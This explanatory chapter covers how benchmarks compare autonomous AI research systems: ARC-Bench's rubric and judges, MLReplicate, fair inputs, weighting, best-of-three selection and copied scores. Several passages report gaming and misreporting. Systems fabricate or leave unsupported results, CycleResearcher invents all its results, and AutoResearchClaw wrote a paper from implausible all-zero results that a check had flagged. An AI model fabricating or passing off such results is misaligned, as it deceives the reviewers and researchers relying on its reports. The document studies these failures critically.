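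Cost is the main reason to use a model as the judge. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert needs about 12 hours to grade one PaperBench submission, which would cost $1,200 at $100 an hour, compared with $66 for o3-mini. Grading all 646 of their runs by hand would have taken about 7,750 hours, nearly four years of full-time work for one person. Without a model judge, they would have had to test fewer systems or run each one only once, which would have made the results less reliable because scores on the same paper often varied a lot between runs.

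A model can also apply the same instructions to every submission. If it is equally strict with all of them, the ranking can be right even if the scores are too low. Human reviewers vary in strictness, and few experts would have time to grade hundreds of submissions. Models aren't perfectly consistent either, and PaperBench's judge can give different answers when it grades the same submission again.

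Model judges are most useful for narrow questions with clear evidence, such as whether a number in a paper matches the results file. AstaBench's judge checks each required step against the paper, the code and the other outputs. In 16% of these checks, the paper appeared to meet the criterion but the code or outputs contradicted it. Broader questions cost less to grade because the judge makes fewer decisions. When Starace and colleagues had their judge grade whole branches at once, the cost of grading one submission fell by a factor of ten with little change in the score, but the method worked poorly on some other submissions.

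Human checks of a sample can show whether a model judge is good enough for a particular benchmark. People agreed with 46 of 50 decisions (92%) by AstaBench's judge. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from 81% to 97%, so trusting differences of a few points between systems would require a larger check. Simpler grading programs need checking too. The maintainers of *CORE-Bench Hard* corrected several grading errors by hand before they declared the benchmark solved. Such errors matter most when scores are high, because a large share of the remaining failures may be grading mistakes.

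## How do the parts fit together in one benchmark?

A judge can check only the files it receives, and those files depend on how the developers wrote the task. Liu and colleagues published ARC-Bench in May 2026 along with their own system, AutoResearchClaw. The benchmark is simple enough to follow from the topic file to the final score. Its main set has 25 machine-learning topics, and an extension adds tasks from other sciences.

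### From topic file to deliverables

In the paper, a topic entry has only five fields: an identifier, a one-line topic, subject tags, a metric, and whether higher or lower values are better. That isn't enough to grade a study. The released version, *ARC Bench* (2026), has much fuller entries. The first topic, called T01 in the paper and ML01 in the release, looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
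| Topic | Compare dropout strategies for preventing overfitting in small neural networks on tabular data |
| Subject tags | Machine learning, regularisation |
| Metric and direction | Test accuracy, higher is better |
| Estimated running time | 240 seconds |
| Briefing | Background, and what a credible study would include |
| Hypotheses | Three measurable predictions |
| Experiment design | Research question, conditions, baselines, metrics, datasets and computing needs |
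| Rubric | Ten weighted criteria |

The metric fits the research question poorly, because the question is whether the choice of dropout method affects a model's calibration more than its accuracy. A system could maximise accuracy without answering that question. The score is determined by the rubric, which does cover calibration.

Liu and colleagues chose topics by three rules. An experiment must run in under ten minutes on one processor core, using standard Python libraries. It must make a genuine scientific comparison between at least two distinct methods, and it must produce structured numerical output that a language model can judge without running the code.

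The release doesn't follow the first rule exactly, since it lists estimates of 12 minutes for one topic and 13 for another. At least three topics also differ between the paper and the release. Topic 16 is time series forecasting in the paper but bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which of several options gives the highest reward, in the release. A new score may therefore not be comparable with the published ones unless both come from the same list of topics.

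These rules let others repeat the benchmark with few resources, but they limit it to small and mostly familiar questions. One hypothesis in the release is that DBSCAN or spectral clustering will separate crescents and rings of points better than k-means. This is a textbook example, and a backbone model could very likely predict the result before running anything. ARC-Bench therefore mainly tests whether a system can carry out and interpret a sound experiment, and it gives only weak evidence of whether the system could discover something new.

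For each topic, a system must submit code, results and a written analysis. For their main comparison, Liu and colleagues evaluated systems at the experiment stage because most of the other systems can't reliably produce a paper without human supervision. A system that runs a good experiment therefore doesn't lose marks for lacking a paper-writing stage. But the score leaves out the literature review and the novelty of the idea, which are large parts of research.

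### Topic T01: dropout and calibration

Dropout is a way to stop a neural network from memorising its training data by randomly switching off some of the network's units at each training step. Normally, all the units stay on when the network makes predictions. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps switching units off during prediction, makes several predictions for each case and averages the probabilities.

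A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the cases where it is 80% confident, it should get about 80% right. A common measure is the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where the $n$ test cases fall into groups of similar confidence, $n_b$ is the size of group $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the model's accuracy in that group and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is its average confidence. A model that is 90% confident in every prediction but right only 80% of the time has an error of 0.1.

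T01 uses small datasets from the scikit-learn library, such as breast cancer measurements, chemical analyses of wine and handwritten digits. The table applies T01's rubric to an imaginary submission. The code is complete, but the system ran every experiment with a single seed. In its report, the system only partly compares the calibration of MC and standard dropout. It correctly notes that accuracy hardly differs, but it never discusses the network without dropout and includes no caveats.

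| Part | Criterion | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Separate implementations of the main dropout variants | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Code | Small network with standard training | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Code | Several datasets, each with a training and test split | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Code | MC dropout averages several predictions | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Execution | Results file with accuracy and calibration for all conditions | 16.67 | 1 | 16.67 |
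| Execution | Several seeds, with the spread between them | 8.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis | Compares the calibration of MC and standard dropout | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Analysis | Discusses whether accuracy differs much less | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Analysis | Compares calibration with and without dropout | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis | Write-up with key numbers, verdicts and caveats | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

The points add up to 66.67, so the overall score is 0.667. Liu and colleagues also define a score that excludes code and divides the remaining points by 75:

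$$\frac{16.67 + 25}{75} = 0.556.$$

The missing seeds directly lower the score by only 8.33 points, although without them any difference between the dropout methods could be luck. A careful judge might also consider this when grading the analysis items, but the rubric doesn't require it.

The rubric is less strict than the hypotheses in the release. The first hypothesis is that MC dropout will have a lower calibration error on at least two of three datasets, averaged over at least five seeds. To earn the marks, a system needs only a sensible comparison and a verdict that follows from its evidence, and "refuted" can earn as much as "supported". This avoids the problem in ResearchClawBench's battery task, where a report lost marks for a harmless difference in method. But it leaves the judge to decide how much a partial comparison is worth.

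### The strict judge

Two AI agents grade each submission independently: Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4. They see the code, results files, logs, write-up and list of claims, as well as the rubric and the topic entry. They apply four criteria to every item:

1. The code has to implement the method it names. The judge checks this by reading the code, since a function called "MC dropout" might actually switch dropout off for predictions.
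2. Every number in the write-up has to match one in the results files or logs.
3. The verdict on a hypothesis has to agree with the data.
4. The experiments have to cover the required conditions, datasets and seeds. Execution items lose marks in proportion to what is missing.

The judge doesn't run the code, so its checks are weaker evidence than PaperBench's fresh run, though they cost less.

If the two agents' scores for an item differ by more than 0.20, the item goes back for another judgement. The final score is the average of the two. The 0.20 threshold catches large disagreements about single items, but it can miss one agent being consistently stricter than the other. If one agent scored every item 0.15 higher, their totals would also differ by 0.15, but no item would go back.

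A separate rule covers runs that exceed their time limit before the system starts writing. The judge marks the code as usual, gives zero for execution and gives at most 0.1 for each analysis item. Even perfect code can therefore earn at most

$$\frac{25 \times 1 + 25 \times 0 + 50 \times 0.1}{100} = 0.30,$$

or 0.067 with code excluded. A system that saved results from most of its experiments before the deadline would still get nothing for execution.

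Combined with the penalty for fabrication, this rule can favor invented results over honest but incomplete ones. An analysis item with invented numbers gets 0.1 to 0.3, so a report whose results were all invented could still earn 5 to 15 of the 50 analysis points. An honest system that ran out of time could earn no more than 5. Giving invented results zero would remove this advantage.

### Results under different weights

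All the systems ran on GPT-5.3-codex with the same time limits. The table's first four numeric columns are Liu and colleagues' averages over the 25 topics. The last two show the total recalculated, first with equal weights for the three parts and then with code excluded.

| System | Code | Execution | Analysis | Published total | Equal weights | Code excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw, guided | 0.968 | 0.578 | 0.523 | 0.648 | 0.690 | 0.541 |
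| AutoResearchClaw, alone | 0.938 | 0.562 | 0.442 | 0.596 | 0.647 | 0.482 |
| AIDE-ML | 0.958 | 0.415 | 0.336 | 0.511 | 0.570 | 0.362 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.712 | 0.442 | 0.261 | 0.419 | 0.472 | 0.321 |

The published totals match the 25:25:50 weights. Liu and colleagues give analysis double weight because they think it best separates research from automated scripting. AutoResearchClaw's headline 54.7% lead over AI Scientist v2 is for the version that received scripted human guidance. Without guidance, the lead was 42%.

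The systems rank in the same order under all three sets of weights, but the margins change. AutoResearchClaw alone leads AIDE-ML by 17% with the published weights, 14% with equal weights and 33% with code excluded. It leads AI Scientist v2 by 42%, 37% and 50%. AIDE-ML's lead over AI Scientist v2 falls from 22% to 13% when code is excluded, because most of that lead came from better code.

The paper calls the score without code the default for comparing systems, yet its main table reports the score with code. This inconsistency didn't favour AutoResearchClaw, since excluding code would have increased its percentage lead over both competitors.

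The order is stable because AutoResearchClaw, even without guidance, beat AI Scientist v2 on all three parts, so no set of weights could reverse their positions. It lost to AIDE-ML only on code, by 0.02, so AIDE-ML would rank higher only if code counted for more than 84% of the total.

In other benchmarks, rankings also often, but not always, stay stable when the weights change. *DSAEval* (2026) ranks 13 data-science agents under 66 combinations of weights for reasoning, code and final results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in all but the six that weighted code most heavily. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, tripling the weight of any one rubric category moved no model by more than one place in the ranking.

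The choice of weights mattered much more in *Dual Exam* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from sixth to second when each of the four domains, rather than each test item, had equal weight. *RubricAtlas* (2026) grades research reports on "consensus" and "differentiating" criteria. Claude came first under all five weightings that included both kinds, but GLM came first when only the consensus criteria counted. Weights matter most when systems have different strengths, so developers should publish the score for each part, as Liu and colleagues did, and let readers try other weights.

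Changing the weights can't show whether a difference is due to chance. Suppose AutoResearchClaw's lead over AIDE-ML varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 25 topics, the standard error of the average lead would be

$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{25}} = 0.05.$$

The 0.085 lead would then be only 1.7 standard errors, so it could be luck, while the 0.177 lead over AI Scientist v2 would be 3.5.

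Failed runs also contribute to the gap. On its own, AutoResearchClaw produced no valid results on two topics, and AI Scientist v2 produced none on six. If all of these topics were scored as zero, AutoResearchClaw averaged about 0.65 on the topics it finished and AI Scientist v2 about 0.55. Failures could then explain nearly half of AutoResearchClaw's lead over AI Scientist v2.

### Topic T10: eight identical zeros

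Topic T10 is about cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will work on new data by repeatedly holding out part of the available data for testing. The goal is to find which method of dividing the data is most reliable when the dataset is small. The metric in the release is estimation bias, the gap between a method's estimate and the model's actual performance on new data.

Liu and colleagues describe a run in which AutoResearchClaw, without guidance, planned to compare eight methods. The program ran, but its results showed zero bias and zero variance for all eight methods, so the comparison was unusable. Such results are very implausible in a real comparison because the methods divide the data differently and should give at least slightly different estimates.

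The zeros passed AutoResearchClaw's check against its register of measured values because they were in the logs. Another check flagged that the conditions were identical and had no variance, but the system still wrote the paper. Its quality review then gave the paper 4 out of 10, below the 5 needed for acceptance. In a guided run, scripted instructions told the system to ensure that the methods gave different results. That run compared nine procedures, found differences, and scored 8.

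The strict judge's second criterion has the same weakness as AutoResearchClaw's number check, since zeros in the report would match zeros in the logs. The third criterion might not help either, because the conclusion that "the methods perform equally well" would agree with the data. To catch the error, the judge would have to find the fault in the code or recognise that the result was implausible.

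A simple program could flag results that are identical across conditions and require the judge to inspect the relevant code before giving any marks for analysis. It shouldn't fail these results automatically, because two methods can legitimately give the same result on an easy dataset.

### When developers test their own system

Liu and colleagues designed the topics, the rubrics, the weights and the system that ranked first. Researchers who introduce a method often design its evaluation too, which tends to produce optimistic results. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* compares papers that introduced a method with later papers by researchers who had no stake in it. New methods beat older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the introducing papers and in 64.3% of the neutral comparisons, so they did tend to be better, but less consistently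 than their developers' results suggested.

This can happen without developers cheating. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* points out that they may pick datasets or settings where their method does well, or gradually adjust the method to the data they use during development. Testing AutoResearchClaw on topics its developers never used while building it would reduce the second problem.

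Half of the ARC-Bench score is for analysis, which includes giving a clear verdict on each hypothesis and reporting numbers that match the results. AutoResearchClaw has a debate stage that produces these verdicts and a register that checks the numbers, and Liu and colleagues credit these features for its lead in analysis. Both requirements are also good scientific practice, so a neutral benchmark developer might well have included them, though perhaps with a different weight.

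T01's rubric has a more specific trace of AutoResearchClaw. It accepts the results file in either of two places, and one of them, `stage-14/experiment_summary.json`, matches that system's numbering, in which stage 14 is the analysis of results. Other systems can use the general location, so they aren't disadvantaged, but the judge may be able to tell from the file names which system it is grading.

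Liu and colleagues offer several safeguards. The judge reads the code instead of relying on the system's description, and two agents from different companies grade every submission. Human experts also graded a subset under the same rules. In that subset, scores for the same item differed by less than 0.10 on average, and most disagreements were about partly implemented methods. The systems also share a backbone model, so if Codex prefers text written by OpenAI's models, for example, it should favour every system about equally.

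These safeguards support the grading, but they can't show that the topics and rubrics were a fair choice. Human and AI judges who apply the same rubric will share any bias in it, though the release lets outsiders inspect and change the rubrics. So far, developers have often evaluated their own systems in later papers too. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.45% on ARC-Bench for its own system, and *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) uses the benchmark to compare a new system with AutoResearchClaw, AIDE-ML and AI Scientist v2.

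ARAC-Bench is a better check because another team built it. Cui and colleagues tested 11 systems on it, and AutoResearchClaw again came first. It scored 67.9 out of 100 without guidance, while AI Scientist v2 came third with 61.7. These two systems rank in the same order as in ARC-Bench, but AutoResearchClaw's lead is only 10%.

For analysis, which covers interpreting and writing up results, AI Scientist v2 scored 19.2 out of 25 and AutoResearchClaw scored 17.4, the reverse of their order in Liu and colleagues' results. ARAC-Bench gives systems the published results to interpret, while in ARC-Bench they interpret results from their own experiments. AI Scientist v2's low analysis score in ARC-Bench may therefore be due partly to failed or incomplete experiments. Ten PhD candidates who ranked the systems for Cui and colleagues also put AI Scientist v2 first for both experiments and analysis,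 with AutoResearchClaw second.

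## What has to be equal for a comparison to be fair?

ARC-Bench and ARAC-Bench each ran all their systems on one backbone model, which rules out different backbones as an explanation for a difference in score. Scores may still differ because one system had a more detailed question, a better search tool, more attempts or advice from a person. A fair-input condition gives every system equivalent information, data and software, and gives none extra help. This is hard to arrange when the systems can't read the same inputs.

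### One specification, six inputs

Gaddipati and colleagues built MLReplicate from eight papers that won outstanding-paper awards at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Six report research on subjects such as language models, fairness and missing data. The other two are position papers, which argue for a view. The researchers turned each paper into a standard specification with its hypotheses, experiment design, metrics and key findings, then converted this into the format each of six systems expects. Because a specification leaves out many details, they set four rules:

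1. The system fills in missing details, such as how to split the data.
2. Nobody gives it information from outside the specification.
3. The goal is a coherent and plausible study, not an exact reconstruction of the paper.
4. All systems receive the same content, whatever the format.

The last rule requires the inputs to be fair, but they weren't. One of the six systems, Tiny Scientist, is a modular program that runs experiments and writes papers.

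| System | Input | Backbone model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | Code template and seed ideas | GPT-4o |
| AI Scientist v2 | Title, keywords, one-line summary and abstract | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini |
| Agent Laboratory | Topic and notes on each stage of the work | o3-mini |
| AI-Researcher | Title and a ranked, annotated list of earlier papers | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini |
| CycleResearcher | Topic and bibliography | Its own 12-billion-parameter model |
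| Tiny Scientist | Research goal and question, in two sentences | GPT-4o |

Agent Laboratory, Tiny Scientist and AI-Researcher were given different information to start from. Agent Laboratory got notes on planning, data, experiments, interpretation and writing, which GPT-5 wrote after reading the published paper. Tiny Scientist got two sentences that GPT-4o had written from the abstract, and had to plan everything else itself. AI-Researcher had to develop an idea mostly from a title and a reading list.

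The manuscripts reflect these differences. Gaddipati and colleagues measured how similar each was to the original paper, on a scale where 1 means the same mix of vocabulary. AI Scientist v2, which had an abstract to work from, averaged 0.42. Agent Laboratory and Tiny Scientist averaged 0.31, CycleResearcher 0.25 and AI-Researcher 0.05. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how much information the input contained, which is hard to reconcile with their rule that all systems receive the same content.

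The comparison is also unequal for the position papers. One argues that conferences should let authors rate their reviewers and should reward good reviewing. A person can defend that view without an experiment, but most of these systems are built to run experiments, so they were attempting a different kind of work from the original authors.

### What MLReplicate found

The researchers planned 48 runs, one for each combination of eight papers and six systems. Three runs produced nothing after the maximum number of retries, which left 45 manuscripts. The researchers rejected eight of these without review because they were under three pages. Three automated reviewers from a conference for AI scientists assessed the remaining 37, and the conference's system accepted ten. Five of those came from Agent Laboratory and none from either version of AI Scientist.

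Three people then reviewed each accepted paper, knowing that an AI system had written it. They were much harsher, with average ratings for every system between "reject" and "borderline reject". They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The rate was 100% for AI-Researcher, whose one accepted paper still had placeholders such as "[Dataset Name]" in its experiments section. It was 67% for Tiny Scientist, 59% for Agent Laboratory and 33% for CycleResearcher.

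The reviewers saw no code or logs, so these rates show only how often they noticed a fabrication. CycleResearcher invents all its results, but its fabrications may be harder to notice because it writes fluently.

The correlation between human and automated ratings was only 0.29 for the overall score, but 0.77 for soundness and 0.84 for the significance of the contribution. With ten papers, an observed correlation of 0.29 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.8. People also reviewed only papers that had passed the automated review, so the comparison leaves out the worst manuscripts, on which human and automated reviewers would probably have agreed. The low human ratings are better evidence against the automated reviewers than the correlation is.

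Costs varied enormously:

| System | Cost per paper | Running time | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher | $0.46 | 4 minutes | 8,100 |
| Agent Laboratory | $0.92 | 18 minutes | 626,000 |
| Tiny Scientist | $1.09 | 46 minutes | 367,000 |
| AI Scientist v1 | about $15 | 8 hours | not given |
| AI-Researcher | $17.72 | 38 minutes | 6,800,000 |

Gaddipati and colleagues' comparison doesn't support their conclusion that workflow design matters more than the amount of computing. They base the conclusion on the cheapest system, CycleResearcher, doing better with human reviewers than the most expensive, AI-Researcher, despite a reported 38-fold difference in input tokens. By their own figures, the 38-fold difference is in cost, and input tokens differ about 840-fold. The conclusion doesn't follow from either ratio, because CycleResearcher is cheap as a result of skipping the experiments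 and the literature search, and the two systems also had different inputs and backbone models. The human ratings for AI-Researcher also come from a single paper.

### Four systems and a competitor's proposals

Ravideshik and Kejriwal compared CycleResearcher, Data-to-Paper and both versions of AI Scientist on 15 research proposals in AI safety and machine learning. FARS had written the proposals and produced a paper from each one, and these papers served as a reference. The four systems ran on GPT-4o, according to the study's cost table.

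Data-to-Paper needs a dataset, so the researchers chose proposals for which FARS had released a code repository containing data. They gave Data-to-Paper the data and the other three systems the proposals. This let all four run, but Data-to-Paper had to find its own question in the data, while the others received one. On a proposal about judging web agents, the reviewers faulted Data-to-Paper's paper partly for failing to connect its method to the evaluation problem, although the system had never received the proposal that described this problem.

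The choice of proposals may also have favoured FARS. It had picked the questions to suit how it works, and a project that ended with a public dataset is more likely to have gone well than one that didn't. Its experiment agent also had access to 160 GPUs.

The researchers had each of the two AI Scientists pursue three ideas per proposal, which produced 45 papers per system. A language model then merged each set of three papers into one. Each merged paper is partly that model's work, and it is likely to seem unfocused because it combines three separate ideas. The researchers could have avoided both problems by asking for one idea per proposal, or by scoring all three papers and averaging the scores.

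GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the papers from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 gave FARS an average of 2.14 and the other systems between 1.67 and 2.00. Gemini and Claude both gave FARS an average of 2.47, and 119 of the 120 scores they gave the other systems' papers were 1.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal report a rank correlation of 0.907 between Gemini's and Claude's scores and take this as evidence that the reviews are reliable, although GPT-5.4's correlation with each of them was about 0.32. The 0.907 comes almost entirely from both models scoring FARS above everything else. Among the 15 FARS papers, the only group in which their scores vary much, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.17, so the two models hardly agreed on which of those papers were good.

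### When a conversion changes the task

A conversion is harmless if it changes only the format. One test is to ask whether a competent person could rebuild the original specification from the converted input. They could if the same fields were just reordered in another file format. They couldn't from a bibliography, because many different studies could cite the same papers, or from a dataset without its question. A conversion can also do harm by adding information, and Agent Laboratory's notes may do this by including decisions that the other systems had to make themselves.

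Experimenters can also measure how a conversion affects scores by giving one flexible system, such as a general coding agent, both versions of the input. If its score changes noticeably, the conversion has changed how difficult the task is.

Even small changes to the wording of instructions can affect results and costs. In October 2025 Bragg and colleagues reworded AstaBench's instructions for two literature-search tasks to reflect the scoring criteria more fairly. General agents improved on one task and had mixed results on the other, and their costs roughly doubled on both. Two of the team's own agents, Paper Finder and Asta v0, were unaffected because they replaced that part of the instructions with their own, so the original wording had handicapped only the agents that followed it.

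When systems need different inputs, developers can give them all the same package of a question, data, references and starter code, and let each use what it can. If a system then ignores the data, that reflects its own limits rather than a lack of access. Developers could instead provide only the inputs that every system can read, but a comparison that includes both CycleResearcher and Data-to-Paper would have almost no inputs left.

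### The backbone model

In MLReplicate, Agent Laboratory ran on o3-mini, a reasoning model, while several of its competitors used GPT-4o. Five of Agent Laboratory's papers were accepted, but the results can't show how much of this was due to the model, the detailed notes or the system's design.

Putting every system on one model solves that problem but can favour some systems over others, because developers tune a scaffold to the models they use. Bragg and colleagues tested many agents with both o3 and the newer GPT-5. ReAct, a simple tool loop, scored 24.8 points higher with GPT-5 than with o3 on SUPER-Expert and 21.1 points higher on E2E-Bench-Hard, while several specialised agents did worse. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to work well in ReAct-style loops. The choice of a shared model may therefore determine which system comes first. Testing with at least two models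 would show whether the ranking depends on that choice.

Some systems don't have a single backbone to replace. Asta v0 sends each problem to one of five specialised agents and uses five language models in total. CycleResearcher, as released, is itself a set of trained models.

In *XScientist*, Luo (2026) held more conditions fixed than most when comparing his own system, also called XScientist, with AIDE and AI Scientist v2 on two AIRS-Bench tasks. All three used GPT-5.6 with the same temperature, random seed and reasoning effort. Each could try three candidate programs, and the official grader scored the results on 4,906 test examples. On a sentence-classification task, XScientist got 81.8% right, AIDE 81.3% and AI Scientist v2 80.5%. The order was reversed when the systems had to rate how similar two sentences are.

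The lead of about half a point over AIDE is roughly one standard error and comes from only one seed. The systems may also score similarly because XScientist contains modified code from AI Scientist v2, which builds on AIDE. Equal limits can favour one design if they are set very low. With only three candidates, a system designed for long searches has little chance to show an advantage.

### Tools, software and hardware

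An agent that scores higher at literature search may reason better, or it may have access to a better collection of papers. To separate these explanations, AstaBench, a benchmark by Bragg and colleagues, provides a standard search tool that covers a large collection of papers and returns only those from before a fixed date. For coding tasks, it provides a notebook that runs Python. Developers can use other tools, but the leaderboard labels each agent's tools as standard, custom interface (the standard search with additions) or fully custom. A separate label shows how open the system is, from open code and model weights to a closed product available only through its own interface.

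In AstaBench's end-to-end results, Panda and CodeScientist scored far above ReAct, but both are labelled "fully custom", while ReAct uses the standard tools. Their lead may therefore come partly from their tools. ResearchClawBench's common scaffold gives bare language models the same tools, but finished agents still use their own.

Equal permission to install software doesn't guarantee equal access to it. On ARC-Bench's physics and biology tasks, AutoResearchClaw's specialised agents had the necessary packages already installed, while its competitors failed to install them.

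Hardware also differed in MLReplicate. AI Scientist v1 had one or more A100 GPUs with 40 to 80 GB of memory each, v2 had two L40S GPUs with 48 GB each, and AI-Researcher had a single RTX 3090, a consumer card with 24 GB. An experiment that one system could run might not have fit on another's machine.

### Time and money

A system can often buy a better score. If it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, it can answer three times and take the majority. With independent errors, its accuracy becomes

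$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784,$$

at three times the cost. Two systems with scores of 70% and 78% may therefore be equally good apart from their spending.

For this reason, AstaBench plots scores against cost. Bragg and colleagues calculate all costs from one frozen price list, so a price cut doesn't make later submissions look more efficient. When they update the list, they recalculate every earlier result. They count discounts for reusing cached text but not for accepting slower service. In their 2025 results, Asta v0 had the highest overall score, 53%. ReAct with GPT-5-mini scored 32% for about four cents a problem, less than a tenth of what the best systems cost.

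Systems given the same token limit can spend different amounts of money. Gemini Flash and Llama Scout cost 3 to 25 times less per token than o3 or Claude Sonnet, but a ReAct agent running on them often took more steps or got stuck in loops, and could cost twice as much overall. Experimenters should choose the limit that matters for their question and report the others.

Time budgets matter most in comparisons between AI systems and people. Luo lists RE-Bench as an eight-hour test of machine-learning research engineering with measured results from human experts. In the evaluation group METR's original 2024 results, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. Reporting only one of these budgets would have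 hidden this reversal. The agents ran on 2024 models, so the results are out of date, and current agents would probably keep their lead for much longer.

Agents and people also get different amounts done in an hour. An agent can write a program in a minute that takes a person all morning, but both have to wait equally long for a neural network to train. Tasks with a lot of programming and little training therefore favour agents when time is short.

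### Number of attempts

Liu and colleagues tested AutoResearchClaw without guidance on the same ten topics in two experiments. In single runs, the average quality score for its papers was 4.03 out of 10, with valid papers on eight topics. When they ran the system three times on each topic and kept the best result, the average was 5.62, with papers on all ten.

The two protocols differ, so the increase doesn't mean that the system improved. If a run produces a valid paper 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of three does is $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99%. Choosing the best paper also raises the average. If a system's scores on a topic are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of three is

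$$\mu + 0.85\,\sigma.$$

A standard deviation of 1.9 points would be enough to explain the whole difference of 1.59. This estimate is rough because the two averages cover different numbers of topics.

Liu and colleagues tested what each part of AutoResearchClaw contributes by scoring every version on the best of three attempts, which makes the comparison consistent. The complete system averaged 5.62, and the version without the debate stage averaged 4.25. In single runs, however, the complete system scored only 4.03. A reader who compared this single-run score with the other version's best-of-three score would wrongly conclude that the debate stage does harm.

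Who chooses the best attempt also matters. If the experimenter keeps the one with the highest final score, as in FML-bench, part of the gain is luck. If the system has to choose before grading, as in MLRC-Bench, extra attempts also test whether it can recognise good work.

### Human help

On the same ten topics, targeted guidance raised AutoResearchClaw's average quality from 4.03 to 7.27, a larger gain than taking the best of three runs. Liu and colleagues wrote the guidance in advance as scripts, so no one responded to the system during the run. On one topic, the script cut the plan from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which the system could finish in time, and specified suitable statistical tests.

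The amount of help did not reliably predict its effect. When the scripts intervened at every stage, mostly to approve what the system had done, average quality was only 5.19. It was 4.28 with guidance only before the experiments and 5.08 with guidance only afterwards, though the latter produced valid papers on just six topics. The number of interventions is also unclear, because the results table lists six for the targeted version and 23 for the step-by-step one, while the text gives 19 and 29. A report of human help should therefore include what people told the system and when. A fair test of two systems would also give both the same advice, if both can accept it.

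People can also help a system after its run. In MLReplicate, Gaddipati and colleagues corrected formatting, citations and figures in the systems' papers before sending them to review. CycleResearcher's output needed the most correction. The corrections didn't change the scientific content, but a reviewer who saw broken references and missing figures might have given a lower score. The reviews therefore assess each system's work together with the editing, and the amount of editing differed between systems.

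### Reused results

Rerunning an older system is expensive, so researchers sometimes copy its published scores. This is reasonable if the tasks, backbone model, limits and judge are the same. Two later papers that use ARC-Bench show why readers need to know where each number came from. The table gives the scores they report for AutoResearchClaw without guidance, along with the original scores.

| Paper that introduced | Stated backbone model | Code | Execution | Analysis | Total |
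|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | GPT-5.3-codex | 0.938 | 0.562 | 0.442 | 0.596 |
| EEM | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.938 | 0.562 | 0.442 | 0.596 |
| EviGraph | qwen-3.6-plus | 93.8% | 56.2% | 44.2% | 59.6% |

EEM is a system that learns from its earlier experiments which new ones are worth running. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* reports a total score of 0.674 for EEM, 13% above AutoResearchClaw. All twelve scores for the older systems, including those for AIDE-ML and AI Scientist v2, match the original paper to three decimal places. According to the EEM paper, every system used the same backbone model, sandbox settings, tasks and scoring protocol, which is consistent with the original experiment. The EEM paper also gives token counts for AutoResearchClaw (843,284 per topic, against 746,857 for EEM), so part of the comparison is apparently a new measurement.

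EviGraph keeps a graph of which evidence supports each claim and repairs weak links before it writes the paper. Ren and colleagues report a total of 86.45% for it and state that EviGraph and the systems they compared it with all used qwen-3.6-plus. But their four average scores for AutoResearchClaw are identical to those Liu and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.3-codex, which would be very unlikely if they had rerun it on a different model. If the scores come from the original runs, EviGraph's 26.85-point lead over AutoResearchClaw reflects differences in both design and backbone model. New runs of AutoResearchClaw on qwen-3.6-plus, with published logs, would allow a comparison of the two designs on the same model.

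Copied scores can mislead even when the backbone model is the same, because a different judge may have graded the new system. Judges can differ widely in strictness, as ResearchArena's three reviewers did. If the new judge is slightly more generous, only the new system benefits. Researchers who can't afford to rerun an older system could have the new judge grade its saved files, if its developers have released them.

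### Comparing designs and comparing products

Two ways of comparing AI scientists are defensible, and they measure different things. One, a design comparison, measures how much a particular scaffold adds. The experimenter changes only the scaffold and keeps the backbone model, tools, budget, attempts and human help the same. Liu and colleagues' main comparison mostly follows this approach, apart from the guided version of their system, and so does Luo's. The result applies to the chosen model and limits, and the method doesn't suit systems whose developers trained a model specially for them.

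A product comparison helps a research group choose which system to use now. Each system runs as its makers ship it, with its own models and tools, since these are part of what a customer gets. The task, the deadline and the judge still have to be the same, and readers need to know the cost. This is usually the only comparison possible for closed commercial systems. Bragg and colleagues worked with some of the makers, including Elicit, FutureHouse and SciSpace, to make sure the tests were fair. Product comparisons go out of date quickly, since a maker can change the model behind a product at any time.

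Problems arise when researchers run one kind of comparison and draw conclusions that need the other. MLReplicate mostly used each system's default or recommended models, as a product comparison would, but its main conclusion is about workflow design. The study with FARS proposals is harder to classify. It ran the other four systems on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and compared their papers with the finished output of FARS, a commercial system. FARS came out ahead, but the study neither isolates the effect of its design nor shows how its competitors perform at their best. If money allows, experimenters can run each system twice, once with its makers' settings and once with settings shared by all the systems. The difference shows how much of a product's score depends on the models and tools that come with it.

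### What to report

Luo lists four groups of conditions that experimenters should fix before comparing systems: task and data, model and provider, budget and tools, and the evaluator and its treatment of failures. The table extends this list to cover the problems in the other studies. A comparison can still be useful if a condition differs between systems, but readers can only allow for the difference if they know about it.

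| Condition | What to report |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Benchmark version, list of topics, and who chose them and why |
| Inputs | The exact input for each system, and who or what converted it |
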